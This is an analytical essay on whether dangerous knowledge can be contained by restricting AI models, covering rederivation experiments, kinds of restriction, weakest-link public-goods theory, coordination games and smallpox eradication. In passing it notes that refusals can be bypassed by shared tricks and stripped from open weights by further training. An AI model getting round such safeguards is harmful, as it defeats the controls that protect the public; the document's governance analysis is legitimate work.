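# The weakest-link argument about containing dangerous knowledge by restricting AI models

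## Dangerous results, rederivation and what it means to restrict a model

The weakest-link argument in AI governance concerns knowledge that someone has deliberately kept secret or destroyed. It holds that if AI systems can work out that knowledge again, restricting them will keep it hidden only if the restrictions cover every system that can do so, including systems that anyone can download and systems built under other governments.

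A *dangerous result* is a piece of knowledge, such as a method or a design, that would let someone who has it cause grave harm. *Containment* means keeping a dangerous result from people who would misuse it, either permanently or for a stated time. A ten-year delay counts as containment if ten years was the aim.

For a long time containment meant guarding documents and the people who had read them. Governments classified reports, and scientists who regretted a finding could leave it unpublished. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) states the customary rule that sensitive findings should be protected and made available only to vetted experts and authorities. This can work even if the result can be rediscovered, as long as few people are able to rediscover it and those few have little wish to. A guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, *we summarized the top info hazard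 articles*, uses "counterfactual rarity" for the question of how many others already have the information or soon will regardless. The more specialised knowledge a result requires, the rarer it is in this sense and the longer it can be kept secret.

Keeping a dangerous result secret has never fully prevented others from working it out. In the 1970s John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, wrote a paper on the design of an atomic bomb. The physicist Freeman Dyson agreed to advise him on the condition that Dyson would provide no classified information. *How large language models can reconstruct forbidden knowledge* recounts that Phillips worked from textbooks, declassified reports and inquiries to companies that sold the relevant equipment. Writing a design paper is far easier than building a bomb, and Phillips was an unusual student with an unusual adviser. But large language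 models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, have been trained on the same textbooks and can combine the information in them far faster.

### From the document to the reasoner

*Rederivation* is working out a withheld result from what is still public, without access to the original. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a test for it. Researchers remove a result and its traces from a model, give the model basic tools that do not contain the result, and ask it for a derivation that an outside checker can verify. A verified derivation counts as a success only if the result did not leak to the model.

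The condition about leaks matters a great deal in practice. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, gave seven AI agents 40 mathematical problems that people or AI systems had solved only that year. Without access to the literature, no agent solved more than 7. With the live web, the best agent solved 27, but 167 of the 181 successes across the web runs came from attempts that had fetched a published solution. Those attempts looked up the answer, which locking away the document does prevent.

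Cryptography offers a case of rederivation where people really had lost the original. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that now protect much of the internet's traffic. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the specifications included "seeds", arbitrary-looking numbers used to define the curves, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation. According to Robinson's *A Good Day for Cryptography* (2026), two NSA engineers had made the seeds in the late 1990s, and years later nobody could remember exactly how. The most popular theory was that one of them had scrambled a joke sentence about deserving a raise.

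In October 2026 an employee of the AI company Anthropic put the question to an internal version of Claude, the company's language model, without mentioning the joke. *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the answer took under 30 minutes. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the time on the clock. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes how Valsorda rewrote the procedure himself to verify the claim. The procedure yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as the agency published, and nobody knows why the agency dropped the rest.

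Guarding the archive would have made no difference here, because it held nothing that needed guarding. Anyone who wants such a result to stay lost has to deal with the systems that can reason their way to it. This case favoured the machine, though, because it could check its guesses against the published seeds and had only the roughly 63 million seconds in a two-year period to try. Most dangerous results come with no published answers to check against, and some need laboratory work that reading cannot replace.

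### A harmless example: the withheld result R

Matrix multiplication provides a harmless example that needs no laboratory. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen published a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices (square tables of numbers) with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. Applying the method repeatedly to the blocks of larger matrices reduces the work of multiplying two n×n matrices from about n³ steps to about n^2.81. Call this method R. If Strassen had burned his notes and told no one, finding R again would have taken only reasoning and public algebra, and anyone who found it could have checked it by multiplying out the brackets.

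Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, came close to building that world. They trained each of three small models to stop recalling a given classic algorithm, and repeated this for 20 algorithms, including Strassen's. Then they set programming tasks with time limits matched to the missing algorithm. The model could run code, and when it failed, a copy of itself acting as a checker sent back comments. Each model had 128 attempts per algorithm at each hint level.

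Without hints, nine of the twenty were never recovered by any model, and R was one of them. A general hint about the approach did not help either. Given a step-by-step description in words, the largest of the three models produced R in 88.3 percent of attempts, another did so in 25 percent, and the third never did. Dijkstra's method for finding shortest routes was much easier, and the three models recovered it without hints in 8.6, 55.5 and 88.3 percent of attempts.

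The training may have left traces of the algorithms, so the successes probably overstate these models' ability. But the models had only 4 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by the standards of 2026. How the largest models would do on R is an open question.

### The capability threshold, and two kinds of compute

The *capability threshold* for a result is the level of ability an AI system needs to rederive it. The threshold varies from result to result. At least one model recovered, without hints, 11 of the 12 algorithms that Zhao and colleagues classed as easier, but none recovered any of the six hardest.

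Whether a model "could" rederive a result depends on how many attempts it gets. One success is enough for someone who can recognise a right answer, as anyone can with R. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 8.6 percent per attempt, ten attempts produce at least one success 59 percent of the time. Zero successes in 128 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 2 percent, and at that rate a hundred more attempts would probably produce at least one success.

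Each attempt uses computing power. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and *inference compute* is the number the trained model uses to work on a task. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model with N parameters on D tokens (word fragments) takes 6 × N × D operations, and generating each token of output takes 2 × N.

More inference compute can help a model solve problems it would otherwise fail. In tests by Yao and colleagues, agents often gave up within minutes. When the researchers kept resuming the session for up to three hours, Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from solving 0 problems to 4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol from 2 to 7, still without access to the literature. But the open-weight models in the same test barely improved, and in the algorithm experiment the checker's comments raised success rates but yielded no additional algorithms.

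Stronger models have gone much further. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) solves a central logic problem of computer science faster than a long-standing conjecture allowed. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. If, to take illustrative figures, such a model had a trillion parameters and had trained on ten trillion tokens, writing those 14 million tokens would take about one two-millionth of the training compute. An organisation with enough compute to train the model could therefore make a great many attempts. An internal model at OpenAI, a competitor, independently refuted the same conjecture at about the same time, and OpenAI released that work in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. OpenAI's refutation would have been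 public even if Anthropic had deleted its algorithm.

### Ways to restrict a model

A *restricted model* is one that its developer or a government prevents from giving a dangerous result to unauthorised users. In the strictest case, no model exists. The table lists restrictions from strongest to weakest.

| Restriction | Who must act | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody trains the model | Every developer with the means, or the governments over them | Yes, whenever someone decides to train it |
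| The developer trains it and keeps it internal | The developer, including its security staff | Yes, by release or theft, and nobody can recall the copies |
| The developer serves it only to approved users | The developer, which must vet and monitor them | The developer can widen or withdraw access, but cannot take back an answer |
| The developer serves it to all, with refusals and filters | The developer | The developer can tighten or loosen them at any time; users sometimes get round them |
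| The developer leaves relevant material out of the training data | The developer, before training | Yes, by anyone who can train the model further or supply the material in a question |

A model that is only used internally can still produce new results. In July 2026, Anthropic published two new attacks found with Claude Mythos, which *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) describes as "(still) unreleased". One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other works on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* explains that neither affects systems in use. If either result had been dangerous, containing it would have depended on the judgement and discretion of the staff who saw it.

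Serving a model only to approved users is a form of *structured access*, in which people use a model through a service that controls who may use it, for what, and under what monitoring. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also describes a looser arrangement, based on medical databases such as the UK Biobank, in which credentialed researchers may download the model itself. The developer then depends on each researcher to keep their copy safe.

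A developer can restrict a model by training it to refuse certain requests or by adding a filter, which is separate software that inspects questions and answers. Both are difficult to use for withheld results. To block R, the developer must be able to recognise it, and a description precise enough for the filter would itself contain the secret. A vaguer filter would have to block most questions about multiplying matrices, nearly all of which come from students and engineers.

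Leaving material out of the training data is less thorough than it sounds. If a result has been successfully withheld, the document describing it is already absent from the data, so the developer would have to remove the public facts that lead to it. *Connecting the Dots*, a 2024 study, tested whether a model can infer missing information from scattered hints.

In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots*, researchers trained a model further using only the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then state that the city was Paris, and it used this fact to answer other questions.

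In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) varied the share of facts that appear exactly once in a model's training. Models trained with a larger share of these facts made more discoveries in both materials science and genomics. Removing enough of them to put a dangerous result out of reach would therefore probably also reduce the model's harmless discoveries in the same field.

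### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

Most of these restrictions assume that the developer still holds the model. With a *closed model*, the parameters, also called weights, stay on the developer's machines, and others can use the model only through a service. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an *open-weight model*. A fully open-source model also comes with its training data and code, so others could in principle rebuild it from scratch. Özcan and colleagues point out that companies often describe a release as "open" when they have published only the weights.

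The weights matter most for containment, because they are enough to run the model and to train it further, which can remove its refusals. A licence may forbid some uses, but it can be hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

Running a downloaded model requires the file of weights, free software to load it, and a computer with enough memory. At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, a model with 4 billion parameters takes up about 8 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop. Storing each parameter less precisely can cut that to about 2 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face, the main public library for such files, were about 400 times larger than others. A model 400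 times the size of the laptop one would fill 3,200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and need a rack of specialised chips, which people can rent by the hour. Once the file is on a machine that can hold it, the model runs without the developer's permission or an internet connection.

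## What makes a problem depend on its weakest link

A single downloaded model can undo the precautions every other developer has taken. Economists call this a *weakest-link problem* because the least effective contributor determines the outcome for everyone. The standard account is Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 paper *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*. It deals with public goods, which are things like flood protection that benefit a whole community once they exist.

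### The island and its dikes

Brooks retells Hirshleifer's main example in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. On the low-lying island of Anarchia, each inhabitant decides how high a dike to build along their own stretch of coast. When the sea rises, it comes over the lowest dike and floods everybody. If inhabitant i builds to height g_i, everyone's protection is G = min(g_i), so an islander whose neighbour has stopped at one metre gains nothing by building to two.

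Economists had usually assumed that contributions to a public good add up, as donations to a lighthouse fund do, so a large gift makes up for a small one. Hirshleifer considered two other rules. Under the minimum, the lowest contribution sets the level everyone gets, as on the island. Under the maximum, which he called "best shot", the highest contribution sets it. When several laboratories look for a vaccine, for instance, the public needs only one to succeed. If three people put in efforts of 1, 5 and 6, the community gets 12 under the sum, 1 under the minimum and 6 under the maximum.

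The rule also affects how people behave. When contributions add up, each person is tempted to free ride, giving little while enjoying what others provide. The temptation is greater under best shot, because one person's success makes everyone else's effort unnecessary. It is weaker under weakest link, because an islander who skimps on the dike gets flooded too. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports games that people played under all three rules. The results strongly supported the prediction that free riding would be least under weakest link and greatest under best shot.

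Brooks thinks the island is a poor example of the theory it is meant to illustrate, because an islander can build a dike around all of their own land, including the inland side. Suppose two people split a square island down the middle. Each has a coast as long as two sides of the square, and the border between them is as long as one side. Either person can enclose their own half for 50% more than the cost of the coastal dike, and then stay dry whatever the other does. So the minimum rule holds only where nobody can buy separate protection. A country can protect itself separately against some dangerous results. If the result is a way of breaking into computers, the country can repair its own machines, which limits the harm but doesn't make the result secret again.

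### Containment as a minimum

To write containment in the same form, give each model i a score r_i for how well its developer or government has restricted it. The score is 0 if anyone can get the dangerous result from the model and 1 if no unauthorised user can. Let a_i be the model's ability and T the capability threshold for the result. Then

C = min r_i, taken over all models i with a_i ≥ T.

Models below the threshold do not affect C. If no model has reached the threshold, there is nothing to restrict yet and C is 1. Each new model above the threshold either lowers C or leaves it unchanged.

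Suppose there are twenty capable models, nineteen with a score of 0.99 and one with a score of 0.10. The average is about 0.95, but C is 0.10 because a person who wants the result can choose which model to ask. Any improvement to the weakest model would raise C, but perfecting the other nineteen would not.

The formula can also be written as C = 1 − max(1 − r_i). Finding a result is a best-shot problem because one success anywhere is enough, so keeping it hidden is a weakest-link problem.

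The minimum describes the situation exactly only if the people looking for the result can reach every model and know which one is weakest. Otherwise it may be closer to what economists call a *weaker-link* problem, in which the lowest contribution matters most but the others still count. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) treats Hirshleifer's minimum and maximum as the extremes of a wider family of rules.

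The harmonic mean, which is the number of models divided by the sum of 1/r_i, falls in the middle of that family. For the twenty models above, it gives 0.69. Perfecting the nineteen good restrictions raises it by less than 0.01, while raising the bad one from 0.10 to 0.20 lifts it to 0.83. Improving the worst model therefore gives most of the possible gain, but the other nineteen keep the result well above 0.10. How much strong restrictions make up for weak ones in practice depends on who is looking for the knowledge and what they can access.

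### Twenty models and a hundred years

Nobody knows in advance how well each model will be restricted, but we can estimate the chance that every restriction holds. Suppose each of 20 capable models has a 5 percent chance of being unrestricted, and that these chances are independent. The chance that all 20 are restricted is then 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. With 100 such models, it falls to 0.6 percent. To have a 90 percent chance that all 20 are restricted, each model's chance of being unrestricted would have to be about half a percent. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

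The chances of success multiply across years in the same way. Nobody can take back a published result, so containment has to hold every year. If it has a 2 percent chance of failing each year, it has an 82 percent chance of lasting ten years and a 13 percent chance of lasting a hundred. Two percent is roughly the combined risk from 20 models that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given year. If the number of capable models doubled every decade, the risk per model would have to halve every decade to keep the total at 2 percent.

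Containment is much more likely to last if the total risk keeps falling. If the yearly chance of failure starts at 2 percent and halves every decade, containment has an 82 percent chance of surviving the first decade, as before, and about a 67 percent chance of never failing, with most of the risk coming in the early years.

The decline has to be fast enough, though. Containment can last indefinitely only if the yearly chances of failure, added up over all future years, come to a finite total. If the chance is 2 percent a year in the first decade, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the total is infinite. Containment then has a 55 percent chance of surviving a century and a 35 percent chance of surviving a thousand years, but it is certain to fail eventually.

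All these figures are correct only if failures are independent, and in practice failures often have common causes. One trick for bypassing refusals may work on many models, and a new government may lift the rules for every developer in a country. If all 20 models always failed together, the chance that none failed would be 95 percent instead of 36 percent. If half of each model's 5 percent risk came from a shared cause and half from separate ones, that chance would be 58 percent.

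Shared causes therefore help containment, because one unrestricted model already does the full damage and it makes no difference if the other 19 fail on the same day. Containment is less likely to hold when one model's failure makes the others less likely to fail. In the extreme case, exactly one of the 20 models is unrestricted at any time, and each is equally likely to be that one. Every model then still has a 5 percent failure rate, but containment never holds. Something a little like this could happen if each developer that tightened its rules drove customers to a rival that had loosened its own.

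Failure risks can also be correlated across years. Suppose the 2 percent annual risk reflects doubt about whether the system works, with an even chance that it never fails and an even chance that it has a 4 percent risk of failing each year. The first-year risk is still 2 percent, but the chance of lasting a century is 51 percent, compared with 13 percent when the risk is known to be 2 percent every year.

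### When everyone would gain and the group still fails

Everyone on the island prefers high dikes all round to low dikes all round, and nobody can profit by holding back, but the group can still end up with low dikes. In the textbook version of the game, which Brooks reproduces, two players each decide whether to pay 1. If both pay, each receives 2 and comes out 1 ahead. If only one pays, that player loses 1. Both paying is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Neither paying is also an equilibrium, because a lone contribution achieves nothing.

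The best-known test of how people behave in weakest-link problems is an experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the design in full. Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University played ten rounds. In each round, every player chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and the experimenters then announced the lowest number chosen. A player received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each player therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

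The first choices were widely scattered, then fell quickly. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* reports that the lowest number was 1 in all seven large groups from the fourth round on. Crawford reports that 72 percent of the players had come down to 1 within ten rounds. The players understood the game. When the experimenters removed the charge for choosing a high number, 84 percent chose 7 immediately, and 96 percent did so by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the charge, 84 percent went down to 1 within five rounds.

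Pairs did far better. When the same two people played together throughout, 12 of 14 pairs reached the best outcome. When partners changed every round, choices drifted with no clear trend, so part of the success of fixed pairs probably came from getting to know one partner. Weber gathered results from several studies that used versions of this game:

| People in the group | Number of groups | Lowest choice in round 5 was 7 | Lowest choice in round 5 was 1 |
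|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The multiplication that makes 20 models fragile largely explains the table. Suppose for simplicity that the other players choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 then beats choosing 1 only if there is at least an even chance that all the others choose 7. A player in a pair therefore needs to be at least 50 percent confident that the other person will choose 7, while a player in a group of 16 needs to be about 95.5 percent confident in each of the other 15. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, make a similar point with a model in which players sometimes make mistakes. Even when the mistakes are small, a sensible player who allows for them ends up choosing 1.

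Growing a group slowly can help its members coordinate if newcomers see the earlier results. Weber started with pairs and added newcomers, nearly always one at a time, until each group had twelve members. In nine of these groups, the newcomers had seen the earlier results. Three of the nine were still at 7 when they reached full size, and two more held at 3 or above for at least two rounds. All five groups that began with twelve people fell to 1, as did all three groups whose newcomers had not seen the history. An agreement that starts with a few developers and adds others once it has a record might benefit in the same way, provided the early members can wait for the rest.

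Caparrós and Finus describe another remedy that worked in the laboratory, which was to let players expel unreliable members. An expelled player's number no longer counted towards the minimum. This remedy would not work for containment, because a developer shut out of an agreement still has its model, and that model's r_i still counts.

The players in these games also had every reason to want the best outcome, and AI developers may or may not have similar incentives.

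### How smallpox was a weakest-link problem, and why it was solvable

The economist Barrett (2007) devotes a chapter of *Why Cooperate?* to weakest links, the global public goods that depend on the states that contribute the least. Eradicating smallpox was one of them. A country that stopped transmission at home could import the disease again from a neighbour that had not. Planners feared this reinfection, which *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a review of the campaign's lessons for malaria, calls "ping-pong smallpox".

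In *Global Disease Eradication*, Barrett writes the condition for eradicating a disease as min(p_1, …, p_N) ≥ p_c, where p_i is the share of people in country i who are immune through vaccination and p_c is the share needed to stop the disease from spreading. p_c equals 1 − 1/R0, where R0 is the number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. Polio has an R0 of about 6, so its p_c is about 83 percent.

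An independent committee of experts certified the eradication of smallpox in December 1979, and the World Health Organization (WHO) ratified the announcement in 1980 (Bhattacharya 2008, *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication*). Of seven attempts to eradicate a human disease, only this one has succeeded so far, according to *Smallpox Eradication*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

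Smallpox could be eradicated because, among other reasons, the vaccine worked, the virus had no animal hosts, and nearly every country stood to gain. *Eradication versus control* (Barrett, 2004) estimates that the United States saved about $150 million a year by no longer having to vaccinate, and that India gained about as much, mainly from avoided infections, for an extra cost of only about $17 million. India had already tried to eliminate smallpox but failed because it lacked technical and managerial expertise. A country that is willing but unable is the easiest kind of weak link to strengthen, because outsiders can supply what it lacks. They did so for smallpox, and rich countries paid about a third of the cost of eliminating the disease in developing ones.

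Even so, the effort to eradicate smallpox "very nearly failed", according to *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007). The WHO's first vote on a budget for the programme passed by a margin of two, and in the first seven years cash contributions from all donors totalled less than $200,000 a year. Barrett puts the return on the international funding at about 450 to 1, and calculates that the United States would have got back about 50 times its outlay if it had paid the entire international bill alone. It still held back, perhaps hoping that others would pay, and Sweden in particular had to make up the shortfall.

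Countries have weaker incentives to eliminate some other diseases. Barrett shows that the last country to act may gain too little from eliminating the disease, even when the world would gain a great deal. As other countries eliminate it, fewer infections cross the border, so the last country has less reason to vaccinate. Assuring that country that everyone else will act then doesn't help. Somebody has to enforce the agreement, but the WHO cannot punish a state that refuses.

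It follows from the formulas that containing a dangerous result is harder than eradicating smallpox in two ways. First, a country could leave some people unvaccinated and still stop the disease, because immune neighbours protected them, but one unrestricted model is enough to defeat containment. Second, countries could stop vaccinating after the last infection and save the money every year. A result that can be derived from today's public knowledge will still be derivable in fifty years, so the restrictions have to stay in place for as long as anyone wants the result hidden.

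### Free riding, races and the unilateralist's curse

Weakest-link problems are easy to confuse with other group failures, such as free riding, that need different remedies. People can free ride, as on the lighthouse fund, only if they can enjoy a good that others provide. In a pure weakest-link problem nobody can, because the smallest contribution sets what everyone gets. But free riding can return when the group has to pay for its weakest member's contribution. Every rich country benefited from vaccination in India no matter which of them paid for it, which helps explain why the campaign was short of money despite its enormous returns.

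In a race, the reward goes to whoever finishes first, so a competitor may cut back on safety for fear that a rival will finish sooner. Anarchia's inhabitants, by contrast, gain nothing from having a higher dike than their neighbours. A race can lead a developer to restrict a model badly, but containment would depend on the worst-restricted model even if the developers weren't racing.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the *unilateralist's curse* in a 2016 paper. It arises when well-meaning members of a group can each take some action alone but judge its value differently. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Most think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. The action goes ahead if the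 most optimistic member favours it, so a group whose members each follow their own judgement will act too often.

Suppose publishing would have a value of −1, where negative values mean harm. Ten scientists each estimate this value with an independent error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each scientist has a 16 percent chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do good, and there is an 82 percent chance that at least one of them makes this mistake. If they average their estimates before deciding, the chance of a wrong decision falls below 0.1 percent.

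The unilateralist's curse is one way containment can fail, and it can happen even when everyone involved wants to prevent harm. The weakest-link structure is more general because it describes how contributions combine, whatever the reason one of them is low. That reason affects which remedies work. Pooling opinions can restrain a well-meaning scientist who has misjudged the risk, but it won't stop a thief, or a government that wants the dangerous result for itself.

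## The argument that every capable model must be restricted

The weakest-link argument has four premises when applied to AI. R now stands for any dangerous result that someone has withheld, with Strassen's matrix method as the harmless example.

1. Any model above the capability threshold can rederive R from public sources.
2. A restriction binds only the model it applies to.
3. Someone who wants R will find and use the least restricted capable model.
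4. A capable model with no effective restriction exists, or will exist.

Therefore, restricting the other models does not contain R.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Somebody will use the unrestricted model, it will produce R, and nothing done to the other models will prevent this. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject or weaken a premise.

### Two refutations on the same day

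The first premise is true only if there is a capability level at which a model could rederive R by reasoning from public knowledge. It looks true by definition because the capability threshold is defined as that level, but the definition doesn't guarantee that the level exists. For some results it doesn't, because they need new experiments or secret data. The premise often holds in mathematics and computer science, where a harmless test of it took place in October 2026.

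The test is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI both refuted. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. It concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT, in which the task is to find out whether some setting of on-off switches meets every condition on a long list. Each condition involves three switches. With n switches there are 2^n possible settings, and ETH holds that every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's count of more than 800 papers that assume ETH or something stronger.

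Anthropic's model found the core of its faster algorithm on 16 October 2026. Novaknown reports that OpenAI's model found one on the same day, and that both papers give the same running time, 2^O(n log log n/√log n). OpenAI published first, on 26 October, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and Anthropic's paper followed. The discovery poses no practical danger. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

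Anthropic describes the two discoveries as independent and concurrent. Its model had the core algorithm ten days before OpenAI published, so it cannot have copied the publication. Still, the matching dates are a little surprising. If each company had been equally likely to succeed on any day in a two-month period, the chance of both succeeding on the same day would have been about 1 in 60.

The same event may have influenced both models. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 open problems, according to *Open No More* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. One of the manuscripts gave a faster way to multiply matrices. Anthropic's paper cites several works on tensors, the mathematical objects behind fast matrix multiplication. In one of these works, from 2024, Andreas Björklund and Petteri Kaski showed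 that a conjecture about tensors and a conjecture about the difficulty of a search problem cannot both be true. The connection was therefore already public, and the new manuscripts may have drawn attention to it. Anthropic's brief account of the discovery does not say whether its model had read the manuscripts.

If something public prompted the discoveries, they would be less independent, but the first premise would be no weaker, because both models would still have worked from public sources. A private leak between the companies would weaken that premise. There is no evidence of a leak here, but outsiders can seldom check where a proof came from. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that rumours circulated among mathematicians in September 2026 about the origins of an earlier OpenAI proof, and that the company denied all the allegations.

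Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that, in addition to ETH, both companies proved in November that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, lists the pair as "dual proofs". But ETH and VP ≠ VNP were famous problems that both companies had good reason to try, and double discoveries attract more attention than single ones, so these cases don't show how often a second company would find an obscure result.

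If Anthropic had judged its algorithm dangerous and withheld it, the secret would have lasted ten days. If both companies had withheld theirs, it would have lasted until a third party succeeded, and nobody knows how long that would have taken. No open-weight model is known to have refuted ETH without access to the published work.

It is now harder to find out whether one could. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs by 28 October, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Cook (2026) describes an elementary proof from a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. A model with web access can look these up, so a fair test would need an open-weight model whose training data ended before October 2026, run offline. Until somebody runs such a test, the ETH case supports the first premise for two of the world's best-equipped developers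 but provides no example of the unrestricted model that the fourth premise requires.

### Capability depends on the model and on how people use it

The formula for containment in the previous section simplified matters by giving each model a single ability score and comparing it with a threshold. What a model can do also depends on how much inference compute its user can afford, what tools it has, who is helping it and what they already know.

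Compute is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose a model has probability p of producing R in one attempt, each attempt uses an amount k of compute, and the user can recognise a correct answer. For small p, an even chance of success takes about 0.69 × k/p of compute. A model with a 10 percent success rate needs 7 attempts for at least an even chance, and a model with a 0.1 percent rate needs 693. But if the weaker model has one-fiftieth as many parameters and writes answers of the same length, each of its attempts uses about one-fiftieth of the compute, so its 693 attempts use only about twice as much as the stronger model's 7.

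The threshold is therefore better thought of as a curve, with model quality on one axis and inference compute on the other. The same model can be below the threshold for a hobbyist and above it for a government, which can afford more compute. A model can also cross the threshold without changing, because computing has become cheaper.

This makes it hard to certify a model as safe. If the true success rate is 0.1 percent, testers need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a success. They might stop after a few hundred and wrongly conclude that the model cannot do the task. The same conclusion would be right for other models, which lack an idea they need and would fail however many attempts they made. Testers can't tell the two cases apart without running more attempts.

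Repetition helps much less when wrong answers are hard to recognise. Suppose a checker accepts every correct derivation but also accepts 1 percent of the wrong ones. About 92 percent of the answers it accepts from the stronger model are correct, compared with 9 percent for the weaker one. If the answer is an algorithm, the user can run each candidate and discard the failures. But if each candidate takes weeks of laboratory work to test, someone using the weaker model would have to test about ten wrong answers for every right one. The curve is therefore steeper for results that only an experiment can confirm, and a weak model does less to threaten their containment.

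How users organise the attempts also matters. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* reports that Anthropic's staff then set Claude Mythos the same problem. Several isolated copies worked out possible approaches, and one copy summarised them for further copies, which worked separately. Mythos solved the problem, often by a different route from OpenAI's. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to reach a solution to another famous problem and built on earlier human research. Few private users could pay for that much work by many agents.

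Expert help can make up for some of what a model lacks. Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* describes a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and two cryptographers in the University of California system who used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, in different ways. Both efforts proved the same result. All three were specialists, so it is hard to tell how far a beginner would have got with the model.

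Knowing that R exists also helps. According to *Open No More*, OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it received. Somebody who knows that a particular problem has a solution can spend the whole budget on it. Knowing whether a conjecture is true or false helps too. Before October 2026, a researcher interested in ETH might reasonably have spent years trying to prove it. Anyone who has heard that it is false will look for a fast algorithm instead. Anthropic's staff had this advantage with the Erdős problem, since they knew that OpenAI had already settled it.

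Restricting models can itself provide this kind of help. If a government orders every developer to block a particular result, they all learn that the result exists and is worth having. An order that covers a whole field reveals less but blocks more harmless work.

Finally, someone who wants to do what R makes possible may be able to use a different result. According to *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult*, Google DeepMind had a method of multiplying matrices with an exponent below 2.37117 by August 2026, compared with 2.81 for Strassen's method, and OpenAI reduced the exponent to 2.25 in October. OpenAI then proved that no method built from ordinary arithmetic operations can have an exponent below 2.25. A filter that recognised only Strassen's method would miss the newer ones. If several results would allow the same harm, containment depends on the one with the lowest threshold.

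This makes the first premise harder to apply. There is no fixed list of "sufficiently capable" models, and a regulator who drew one up would have to assume a particular budget and kind of user. A threshold low enough to cover rich, expert users would restrict many models that are harmless in almost everyone else's hands.

### What a restriction on one model does to the others

The second premise is true of permissions. When a developer trains its model to refuse a request, a rival's model still answers it. A law can bind many developers, but only those within its jurisdiction. Users can also combine models to do things that no single model allows.

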